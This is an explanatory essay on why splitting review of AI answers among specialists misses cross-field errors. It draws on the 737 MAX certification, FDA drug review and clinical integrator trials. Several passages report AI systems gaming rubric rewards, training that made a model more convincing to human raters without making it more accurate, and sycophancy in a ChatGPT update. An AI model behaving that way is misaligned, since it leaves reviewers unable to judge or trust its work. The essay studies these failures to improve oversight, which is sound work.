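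The design also assumes that one specialist's option contains the whole answer. Suppose a patient's kidneys fail after they take two heart drugs (an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic) and a painkiller (an NSAID), and the question is which treatment was responsible. The options are the heart drugs, the painkiller, an antibiotic and a cancer drug. The cardiologist says no, because the heart drugs alone would not have caused the injury. The rheumatologist says no to the painkiller for the same reason, and the other two specialists also say no. All four are right, but none of the options is correct because the heart drugs and the painkiller caused the injury together.

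When all four options are wrong, an AI's choice would still differ from a randomly chosen rejected option 75% of the time. The formula would therefore give the AI an accuracy of 25% on such questions, even though every answer would be wrong.

A more serious problem is that the hospital might not be able to tell that it had asked such questions. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions need two fields, the AI is right on 80% of the others, and the specialists never make a mistake. The 800 ordinary questions produce 200 yes answers, of which the AI agrees with 160, and 600 rejections, of which it avoids 560. The 200 two-field questions produce only rejections, and the AI avoids 150 of them. The hospital therefore sees 800 rejections, of which the AI avoided 710.

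These counts are exactly the same as in the earlier example with mistaken specialists, but the AI is now right 64% of the time instead of 80%, because it gets wrong every question that needs two fields. The hospital could not tell from these totals whether it needed better specialists or better questions.

Asking more specialists about each question does not solve this. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019) points out that rejecting all the options but one is equivalent to giving the right answer. In the kidney example, however, all four options are wrong, so correctly rejecting three would make the fourth look right.

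The hospital could add "an interaction between treatments" as a fifth option, but whoever writes the question would have to think of including it, and the hospital would need someone competent to judge it.

Sometimes two of the listed options are right, as when a patient has both heart disease and kidney disease. *Complementary to Multiple Labels* (Gao, Xu and Zhang, 2023) shows that standard methods give distorted results in such cases, and proposes a correction based on which labels tend to occur together. That correction would not help with the three-drug plan, because a reviewer cannot report a fault in the combination by giving a verdict on a single part.

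Most treatment plans are not multiple-choice questions. Yin and colleagues accept that their method may not suit open-ended tasks, but suggest that people could turn some into a list of options. When a software service fails, for example, each team of engineers could say whether the fault lies in its own component. But two components can each work as designed and still fail together, and then every team could truthfully report that its component was not at fault.

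### Finding the answers that are wrong

Even a perfectly accurate average does not identify which answers are wrong. In the example where the AI avoided 93% of rejected options, 1,000 rejections would expose 70 answers as wrong. The formula implies that about 210 are wrong in total, which leaves about 140 unidentified among the 930 answers that passed.

Rejecting one option per question exposes a third of the wrong answers when there are four options, but only one in 15 when there are 16. A hospital could still use the average to decide which of two AI systems to buy, but not to approve an individual answer.

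### What training on partial approval rewards

Developers could also have specialists review whole plans, then train an AI to produce plans that the specialists would approve. Under split review, the harmful three-drug plan would earn the same reward as a safe one. The AI would learn to correct the faults that reviewers can see, and might or might not correct the others.

This can make the reviewers' reports less reliable even as the AI improves. In an earlier example, 8% of a system's answers contained an error, half of these errors were cross-field, and reviewers reported an error rate of 4%. If training removed all the within-field errors and none of the cross-field ones, the true rate would fall to 4% and the reported rate to 0.4%. The reviewers would then detect a tenth of the errors instead of half.

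Training may also make hidden faults more common if those faults tend to accompany something that reviewers like. Research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, shows how this can happen. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare an AI's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the AI to earn high scores, or rewards, from that model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how a bias in the comparisons enters the rewards and then grows during training. According to the summary of the theory in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether training increases or decreases sycophancy depends on whether agreeable answers already tend to earn higher rewards than others.

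The same could happen with treatment plans. Each specialist might prefer plans that include every recommended drug for the condition they treat. Plans with more drugs have more possible interactions, so training could increase harmful combinations even though no specialist wanted them. A second opinion from the same specialty might not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that people who work under the same conditions can share a bias, which checking for agreement does not remove.

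### Evidence from training on imperfect approval

Training an AI on human approval can make it harder for people to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which people judged whether a model's answers to questions were correct. They were wrong 42.9% of the time before the model was trained this way and 58.5% of the time afterward. The model had become more convincing but no better at the task.

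OpenAI encountered a related problem in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to the GPT-4o model that led it to flatter users, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. If so, testing each change separately had missed a problem caused by their combination.

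The experiments closest to split review train an AI on a *rubric*, a checklist of separate criteria for each question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mistakes in applying a checklist from faults the checklist does not mention. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions and used another AI to apply the checklist.

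A more accurate checker solved much of the first problem. With a weak checker, the share of newly credited medical criteria that three stronger AI judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Training the medical model with the strong checker did not fix the second problem. Judges who used the checklists preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When the same judges compared answers without a checklist, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the checklists' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get factually right. Similarly, better specialists would not provide a standard for judging the combination.

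*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that how developers combine the separate verdicts also matters. The researchers trained a small medical model on the sum of its scores for individual criteria, then tested it on physician-written criteria that they had not used in training. An AI judge applied both sets of criteria.

| How the training combined the criteria | Score on the checklist | Score on the physicians' criteria |
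|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Added up separately | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| In groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| In rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When criteria count separately, an AI can make up for missing the most important one by meeting several easy ones. Before training, the researchers edited some of the model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training, the model's answer to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that question, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

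Grouping the criteria recovered only part of the loss. The researchers conclude that their fix stops "where the dimensions meet", because the groups' scores are still added together and extra material can still earn credit.

Split review already avoids some of this if any specialist can reject a plan, because a good score from the rheumatologist then cannot offset a bad one from the cardiologist. But requiring every criterion to be met helps only with the criteria that someone has written down.

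These checklist experiments used small models and AI judges, and their criteria did not correspond to professional fields. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on separate criteria lowered the quality of answers in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it in creative and other writing. The experiments show that training on separate verdicts can make answers worse overall, but they do not show how often it would increase cross-field errors.

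### Giving reviewers a better signal

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses training by evaluators who see only part of what an AI did. It proves that if the AI that earns the most approval is not among the best by the evaluators' real goals, it must lead them to overestimate its work more than the best would, put too much effort into justifying its work to them, or both. Specialists can avoid this limited view by reading the whole plan, but they may still be unable to judge parts of it.

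Developers could try to take into account what each reviewer can judge. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes interpreting feedback with a model of what the evaluators believe about the AI's behaviour. A cardiologist's approval would then count as evidence only about the heart treatment, not the whole plan. Training would no longer reward a combination of treatments that nobody had checked, but the AI would not learn which combinations are harmful.

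Showing reviewers the consequences of a plan could supply some of that missing information. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators saw a simulation of the results of an AI's advice before they rated it. Across three kinds of advice, and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced more useful AI systems than training on immediate reactions. A rheumatologist who saw a patient's kidneys fail two weeks into the plan could reject it without knowing why the drugs were dangerous together. But the simulation would have to include the drug interaction, so someone would need to know about it already or learn about it from real patients.

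## What happened when regulators reviewed one system in separate parts?

Regulators who certify aircraft also divide the work among specialists. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, investigators reconstructed in unusual detail what each specialist had known. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. On both flights, false readings from a sensor caused the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

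The FAA then asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. This panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, also describes the oversight of MCAS as fragmented.

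### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. US rules require the control column to respond smoothly, but in a tight, fast turn that manufacturers must test, pilots felt its resistance slacken as they pulled back. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface on the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser tilts too far, the elevator cannot counteract it.

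Boeing's original version of MCAS for the MAX worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

An earlier version of MCAS, on a US Air Force refuelling tanker, had protections that the MAX lacked. Boeing added similar ones after the crashes.

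| | Air Force tanker | 737 MAX as certified | 737 MAX after the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used at a time | At least two | One | Two |
| Repeated activation | No | Yes | Only after the angle of attack returns to a low value |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no overall limit | Stops while the elevator can still control the aircraft |

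The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser. When the pilot corrected this with the electric trim switch and let go, MCAS reset, waited five seconds and tilted the stabiliser again. Each activation moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so two full activations without a correction would move it 5 degrees in total. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

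### How the review divided the aircraft

Legally, the MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to show only that the parts it had changed, and any parts those changes affected, met the safety rules. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the review because they were the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. A hospital would make the same mistake if it added an NSAID to a treatment plan and checked only how the NSAID affected the other drugs, not whether they made the NSAID more dangerous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends that regulators also examine the areas "affecting a change".

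Two main certification plans covered MCAS, one for the elevator and stabiliser and the other for the autopilot and flight computer. Boeing had based many of its documents on those for the previous model, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of the new ones. No safety analysis covered the whole function from the sensor to the stabiliser.

Boeing analysed how several failures might combine, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it considered only what it saw as the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had already given that case the worst possible rating, catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had also made a false reading from one sensor dangerous, and that was more likely to happen.

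The safety analysis also fell behind the design. It covered Revision C of the software requirements, under which MCAS worked only at high speed. Revision D extended it to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to update the analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

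### Who knew about the redesign

Different groups had different descriptions of MCAS.

| Group | What they knew |
|---|---|
| FAA flight-test staff | MCAS now worked at low speeds as well |
| FAA certification engineers | MCAS modified an existing system, speed trim, and would activate only in limited conditions |
| FAA staff who set training requirements for pilots | Limited information about MCAS, and nothing about the redesign |
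| Airline pilots | Nothing from the operations manual, because Boeing had removed the description |

The Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the redesign (quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*). FAA engineers did not examine MCAS in detail until after the first crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

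The descriptions could easily diverge, as they did on the morning of March 30, 2016. At about 8 a.m., two senior Boeing managers approved the redesign. At 11:16 a.m., Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

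The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA staff who assessed training would not have realised how much information they lacked. A complete description of an earlier design gives reviewers no sign that later changes are missing, so they don't know to ask about them.

### Figures borrowed from another field

Boeing's analysis used two figures from FAA guidance written for a different purpose, flight testing. That guidance often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a fault and another three to react. Boeing assumed airline pilots would respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation within the same four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser only 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome easily.

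But a test pilot knows which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure, and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. An uninterrupted MCAS activation takes about nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees. False sensor readings also set off other warnings, including a shaking control column and incorrect speed and altitude displays. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of these at once.

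The other figure concerned probability. Boeing rated one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain less common conditions. The system itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that engineers were meant to use the one in 1,000 figure to choose which handling tests to fly, not to calculate the risk of a failure.

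Both mistakes resemble cross-field errors. A flight-test specialist would recognise the figures as standard, and a safety analyst could confirm the arithmetic. To find the problem, someone had to know both what the figures were for in flight testing and how Boeing was using them in its safety analysis.

### Was divided review the cause?

Boeing's decisions about what to disclose offer another explanation. In 2013, a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to their minutes, calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. Boeing also never told the FAA that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

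Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system to regulators, described it as new and reported that it now worked at low speeds. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the system's existence, but argues that the company played down its importance. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* similarly reports that the earliest meetings with the FAA covered MCAS only briefly. Both accounts could be true, because when review is split, a company can mention every important fact to someone at the regulator without giving any one reviewer enough information to see the danger.

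Critics also blame the FAA for delegating too much of the review to Boeing. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016, the agency had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's approval organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept the right to approve the safety analyses in both MCAS plans, but it delegated that approval to Boeing for one plan in December 2016 and for the other in January 2017, two months before certification.

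The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but that extensive delegation is not unsafe in itself if the regulator stays engaged. Keeping the approvals within the FAA would not have been enough on its own, because the documents it received left out key details, including which signals MCAS used. One of the people who asked the right question was a Boeing engineer with authority to act for the FAA, who asked colleagues in December 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS dangerous.

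Commercial pressure helps explain why Boeing described MCAS as it did. The company wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. In May 2013, its chief engineer for the MAX listed MCAS among the risks to that goal. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved work for the FAA. However, this evidence does not show that cost influenced the engineers who later considered what would happen if a sensor failed.

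Those engineers' discussions are the strongest evidence against blaming divided review alone. In June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his corrections, they discussed repeated activations and false sensor readings. One colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down at once if the data were faulty. On June 22, the group met and decided that MCAS's effect was small compared with the other effects of a sensor failure, and that MCAS did not need a redesign. Boeing later said the group had expected pilots to manage the problem with familiar techniques.

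The FAA probably missed the danger in part because its reviewers each had a different piece of the information. Boeing had all the pieces, and some of its staff put several together, but they relied on a wrong assumption about pilots. An integrator who shared that assumption could have read every document and reached the same conclusion.

### What an integrator could have found

Neither investigation sorts the failures by what an integrator at the FAA could have discovered, but their findings suggest the following division.

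| Problem | What the integrator would have needed |
|---|---|
| The certification plans did not mention low speeds | A conversation with the FAA's own flight-test staff |
| No safety analysis covered MCAS as a whole | The documents Boeing had submitted |
| The four-second response time had little support | The FAA's guidance and published research on pilots |
| MCAS relied on one sensor | Probably an answer from Boeing |
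| The analysis of combined failures left out MCAS | An internal Boeing document |
| A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond | An internal Boeing document |

The first three would have given an integrator good reason to ask about the others. For example, anyone writing a single account of MCAS would have had to state where the system got its information, and would have found the submitted documents unclear on this. An integrator could then have insisted on an answer if they had the authority to withhold approval, but might have left the gap if they could only summarise the other reviewers' work.

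Each of Boeing's system teams both designed its system and assessed its safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not identify an independent group that coordinated these assessments, though an integrator inside Boeing would have had access to everything. The review recommends that manufacturers have a safety group that is separate from the designers and has the authority to influence the design. Boeing also documented its design assumptions separately from the requirements that engineers had to verify, so there was no clear procedure for rechecking the assumptions when the design changed. Assume-guarantee reasoning addresses this weakness by making each assumption part of the check.

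### What changed before the aircraft flew again

The FAA approved every MCAS change itself before it let the MAX return to service in November 2020. According to the FAA (2020), more than 40 engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked full time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. Boeing also had to produce an *integrated system safety assessment* covering MCAS as a whole, the kind of document that had been missing.

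This assessment appears to have uncovered a danger that played no part in the crashes. The FAA says a review of the assessment identified a very rare flight computer failure that could also move the stabiliser and would have required a quick response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that compares the aircraft's two flight computers and shuts down faulty commands. However, the FAA's technical advisers say that what seems to be the same problem was discovered in simulator tests, so the written assessment may not be the only reason it was found.

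Those advisers formed a Technical Advisory Board, whose members had not worked on the original certification and included several people from other government agencies, such as NASA. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) lists 11 tasks that the board required before the aircraft could return. One was to show that MCAS worked properly with the rest of the trim system and with the spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift. Engineers had already done an analysis that worked up from individual failures to their effects. The board also wanted one that worked down from the whole aircraft, to check that the first had not missed any important combinations of failures.

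The board is a useful model for an integrator because its members could challenge the assumptions of both Boeing and the FAA's certification office. The FAA has used it again for the Boeing 777X, according to an announcement reproduced by Union College. But the MAX review was an easier test than the original certification, because everyone already knew that MCAS was dangerous and roughly why. The flight computer failure is therefore better evidence that such a review can find unfamiliar problems than the MCAS repairs are.

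The FAA's independence from Boeing was still a concern. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots would respond to an MCAS failure. If so, the company had affected the evidence on the same assumption about pilot response that had failed before.

Congress changed the aircraft certification process in December 2020. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, the law requires interdisciplinary project teams of experts from the FAA and other federal agencies. It also requires a comprehensive safety analysis of design changes, and the FAA must directly approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

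The project teams may not be enough to catch another problem like MCAS. Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* describes them as a requirement for new products or systems, but Boeing had presented the MAX as a changed version of an old aircraft and MCAS as an addition to an old system. The required analysis of design changes is at least as important, because it applies whether or not the manufacturer calls something new.

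A revised Changed Product Rule would address the same weakness. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to existing aircraft. The agency's page still lists two of the Inspector General's 14 recommendations as open. One would update the rule to cover such additions, and the other would set clearer procedures for the FAA group that assesses how pilots will operate an aircraft.

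### How the United States reviews drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides the review of a new drug among specialists, much as a hospital could divide the review of an AI's answer. Physicians evaluate the clinical trials, and statisticians check the analysis. Toxicologists examine the animal studies, while clinical pharmacologists study how the body absorbs and removes the drug. Other experts assess its manufacture.

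Suppose a drug damages rats' kidneys, but only at blood levels three times as high as patients normally reach. The toxicologist might reasonably accept that margin. The clinical pharmacologist finds that some older patients clear the drug slowly, as is common. The physician and the statistician see few side effects in the trials, which included hardly any older people. Each finding may be acceptable alone, but together they suggest that older patients could reach the level that harmed the rats, and that the trials would not have revealed the problem.

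A *cross-discipline team leader* is responsible for making such connections. The leader, who often also leads the physicians' team, coordinates the reviewers, works through issues that involve several disciplines, and writes a memo with an overall recommendation. In this example, the leader could ask the company for data on older patients before the FDA made its decision. No one at the FAA appears to have had both this kind of overview and an assigned responsibility for making connections when it reviewed MCAS.

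In 2019, the FDA announced it would move from separate reviews by each discipline towards a single integrated document. The new format has an executive summary, a joint assessment organised around the most important issues, and a section of supporting analyses. The agency wanted the disciplines to work together on shared problems and repeat less background. In the example, the reviewers would write one section about kidney damage, so a reader wouldn't have to gather the information from four documents.

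Critics worried that combining the reviews would lose information. In 2020, Matthew Herder, Christopher Morten and Peter Doshi published a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* with "Legal Concerns and Knowledge Lost" in its title. Separate reviews let an outsider see what the statistician concluded and whether the physician agreed, but a joint review can replace their conflicting judgements with wording that both accept.

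US law offers some protection against this by requiring the FDA to publish a summary of the disciplines' conclusions, including important disagreements within the team and how the agency resolved them. The law also treats a scientific review as the reviewer's own work, which managers may not change once it is final. These rules cannot preserve doubts that someone drops during an early meeting.

An organisation that reviews AI answers could avoid much of this trade-off by asking specialists to record their own findings before writing the joint assessment. As in a group discussion, these first notes should list facts and concerns before verdicts. Keeping the notes alongside the joint assessment would also help the organisation trace a missed error. If the toxicologist had recorded the kidney damage and the joint assessment left it out, the error would have come from combining the findings rather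 than from the toxicologist's review.

### Reviewing answers in volume

Aircraft and drug reviewers have far more time than most people who check an AI's answers. Boeing applied to certify the first MAX in June 2012 and received approval almost five years later. The FDA usually aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of completing an initial 60-day check of the application. A hospital that produced 100 AI-written treatment plans a day would have 36,500 to review each year. The FAA spent 60,000 hours on the MCAS changes, roughly a year's work for 30 full-time staff. If the hospital had that many hours each year, its specialists and integrator together would have less than an hour and 40 minutes per plan.

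A long review is also easier to justify for an aircraft or a drug because one approval covers thousands of flights or patients, while an AI's treatment plan usually covers one patient. The regulators' methods are therefore better suited to approving the AI system itself, or a type of plan it often produces, than to approving every answer. But a plan for a patient with an unusual combination of diseases may not resemble anything the reviewers approved in advance.

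A design can also change during a long review, as MCAS did. This could happen on a smaller scale if an AI revises its plan in response to each specialist. A cardiologist might approve a plan with paracetamol before the AI switches to an NSAID at the rheumatologist's suggestion, so the cardiologist's approval would apply only to the old plan. Software could easily prevent this, even for thousands of plans, by attaching each approval to a particular version and reopening it whenever a drug changes.

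## Can a generalist reviewer or an AI assistant check where fields meet?

Hospitals already employ people whose work crosses specialties. A pharmacist reviews every drug a patient takes, whoever prescribed it. A geriatrician, a doctor who specialises in older people, looks after a patient's heart, kidneys and memory while a surgeon repairs a broken hip. Randomised trials have measured how much patients gain from these integrators.

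### Pharmacists and geriatricians

*Medication review in hospitalised patients to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Bülow, Clausen and colleagues, 2023) combined 25 trials with a total of 15,076 patients. In the trials, a pharmacist, doctor or other professional went through each patient's full list of drugs and recommended changes. A risk ratio below 1 favours the review.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
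|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.96 | 0.87 to 1.05 |
| Return to hospital | 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Emergency department visit | 0.84 | 0.68 to 1.03 |

The reviews probably prevented some readmissions. If 30 of every 100 patients would otherwise have returned to hospital, a ratio of 0.93 means about 28 did. The trials found no clear effect on deaths.

The OPERAM trial (2021) suggests that some of the benefit of a review is lost because recommendations aren't carried out. It enrolled 2,008 people aged 70 or over in four European countries, all with several chronic conditions and at least five regular drugs. For half of the groups, a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed the drugs with the help of software. They found at least one unsuitable or missing drug in 86% of these patients. Two months later, at least one recommendation had been carried out for only 62% of the patients with such a problem. Over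 the following year, 21.9% of the reviewed patients had a drug-related hospital admission, compared with 22.4% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

An integrator can appear to do harm. In the HOMER trial (2005), pharmacists visited patients over 80 at home after an emergency admission, and the visited group had 30% more emergency readmissions than the control group. Patients who understood their drugs better may have sought help sooner, or they may have taken more of what their doctors had prescribed and had more side effects.

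The results for hip fractures are somewhat better. In *Reducing Delirium After Hip Fracture*, Marcantonio, Flacker and colleagues (2001) had a geriatrician visit patients daily and advise the surgical team. Delirium, a sudden state of confusion, developed in 32% of these patients and 50% of those with usual care. But the trial had only 126 patients. In 2014, Watne and colleagues tested a geriatric ward in a trial of 329 patients in Oslo, and the rates were 49% on that ward and 53% with usual care. In 2015, Prestmo and colleagues reported a trial of 397 patients in Trondheim. Four months after the fracture, patients treated on a geriatric ward scored 5.1 out of 12 for mobility, compared with 4.4 for those on an orthopaedic ward.

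Eamer, Taheri and colleagues (2018) reviewed eight such trials, seven of them on hip fractures, and found that patients with geriatric care were 29% less likely to leave hospital for a place with more support than they had needed before. Their risk of death was 15% lower, but the confidence interval ran from a 32% reduction to a 5% increase.

These trials don't show what share of cross-field errors the integrator caught. They recorded patients' outcomes instead, and they tested whole programmes that also changed nutrition, pain relief and rehabilitation. OPERAM does show that a reviewer can find many problems without improving the outcome that matters, partly because other people have to act on the advice.

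An integrator also has to understand enough of every field involved. A pharmacist can recognise the three-drug combination because all three treatments are drugs, but might not notice that a rehabilitation programme demands more exertion than the patient's heart can manage. A geriatrician covers more fields in less depth. Drug regulators deal with this problem by giving their cross-discipline leader a team of specialists to question, which takes months.

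A generalist AI has the breadth that these people lack, so another AI, perhaps working with a human specialist, is the obvious candidate to check how the parts of an AI's plan fit together. Researchers have proposed several ways of arranging this, but only some of them lead anyone to examine the parts in combination.

### Testing an assistant with sandwiching

Before relying on an AI assistant, a hospital would want to know whether it helps reviewers check things they don't fully understand. Researchers can test this with *sandwiching*. They choose a task that specialists can do but that neither the AI nor ordinary participants can do reliably alone. The participants work with the AI, without help from specialists, and the researchers compare the results with the specialists' answers.

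Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues, reports an early experiment of this kind. Participants could chat with an unreliable language model while they answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY, a test about long passages that they had too little time to read properly. People using the model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it.

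Without training in the subjects, the participants must have accepted some of the model's correct answers and rejected some of its wrong ones. That is encouraging for a rheumatologist reviewing a plan that includes heart drugs. But each MMLU question belongs to one subject, so that experiment tested whether an assistant can supply missing knowledge. The QuALITY experiment tested whether it can make up for missing time. Neither required participants to notice a conflict between two answers that are each acceptable on their own.

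Researchers could use sandwiching to test this by giving cardiologists a whole treatment plan and an AI assistant, then comparing their verdicts with those of a panel that included a pharmacist and a kidney specialist. This would measure how well reviewers check the interactions between fields only if the researchers include tasks that depend on those interactions. Sandwiching also needs someone who knows the right answer. For a plan that spans ten fields, there may be no single person who does, and the researchers would then have to assemble a large panel for every test case.

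### Dividing the task into smaller ones

Another approach is to break a task into pieces that a person or an AI system can manage. OpenAI tried this with entire novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model based on GPT-3 summarised short sections of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had a single summary. People could judge each summary against the short text it came from, so they could train the model without reading the whole novel.

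The method produced sensible summaries, but only about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people who had read the book. Many read like lists of events. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to keep. A detail in the first chapter, such as a character's limp, may not matter until the last one. Whoever summarises the first chapter has no reason to include it, and whoever combines the summaries later cannot restore it. OpenAI gave the model summaries of earlier sections as context, which helps it follow what came before but doesn't show which details will matter later.

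The same would happen with a treatment plan. A worker who summarises the cardiology section might write "blood pressure well controlled on standard drugs", which is true but omits the ACE inhibitor and the diuretic. The worker who combines the sections would then see the NSAID but not the drugs it could interact with. This kind of task decomposition checks each part, but it can check how the parts interact only when the summaries keep the relevant details.

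An organisation could instead divide the review by the ways the plan might hurt the patient, not by profession. One worker would look at everything in the plan that affects the kidneys, another at everything that increases bleeding, and a third at everything that causes drowsiness. Each would see the full plan and answer a narrow question about it. The three-drug error would then fall entirely within the kidney worker's task. This arrangement finds only combinations that cause a listed harm, so it depends on the list being complete, but a list of organs and common harms is much shorter than a list of all dangerous combinations.

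### Critics that read the whole answer

An AI critic reads a finished answer and writes down what is wrong with it, and a person then decides whether the criticism is right. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built a critic for computer code. They had people insert mistakes into model-written code and describe each one as if they had just found it, then trained the critic on these examples and on people's ratings of critiques. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time.

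The critic also reported problems that did not exist. When a person worked with the critic, the pair caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms. Working this way suits specialist reviewers, who may find it much easier to check a specific warning than to think of it themselves. A rheumatologist who reads "naproxen may reduce blood flow to the kidneys in a patient on these two heart drugs" can look it up in a few minutes.

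Most of these bugs, however, were each confined to one place. When OpenAI announced the work, it acknowledged that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, and that it had focused on errors a critic could point to in one place. A cross-field error is spread out by definition. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a critic can help people find errors within a field, but weaker evidence that it can help them find the cross-field errors that split review misses.

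A critic can look for conflicts between parts if someone asks it to. It could check, for each pair of fields, whether anything in one field's part makes the other's unsafe. It could also compare full lists of the organs and enzymes that each treatment strains, which would be slow work for specialists.

False alarms then become the main problem. If the critic wrongly reports a conflict in 2% of safe pairs, independently of one another, about 60% of sound ten-field plans will receive at least one false warning. Someone has to read every warning, and a specialist who has dismissed the last twenty may dismiss the next one even if it is correct. Specialists also have nothing specific to check when the critic gives no warning. If it reports no conflict between cardiology and rheumatology, that report is their only evidence that none exists.

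A critic who sees the full plan does check how its parts combine, provided the critic has the relevant knowledge and is instructed to do so.

### Debate between two AI systems

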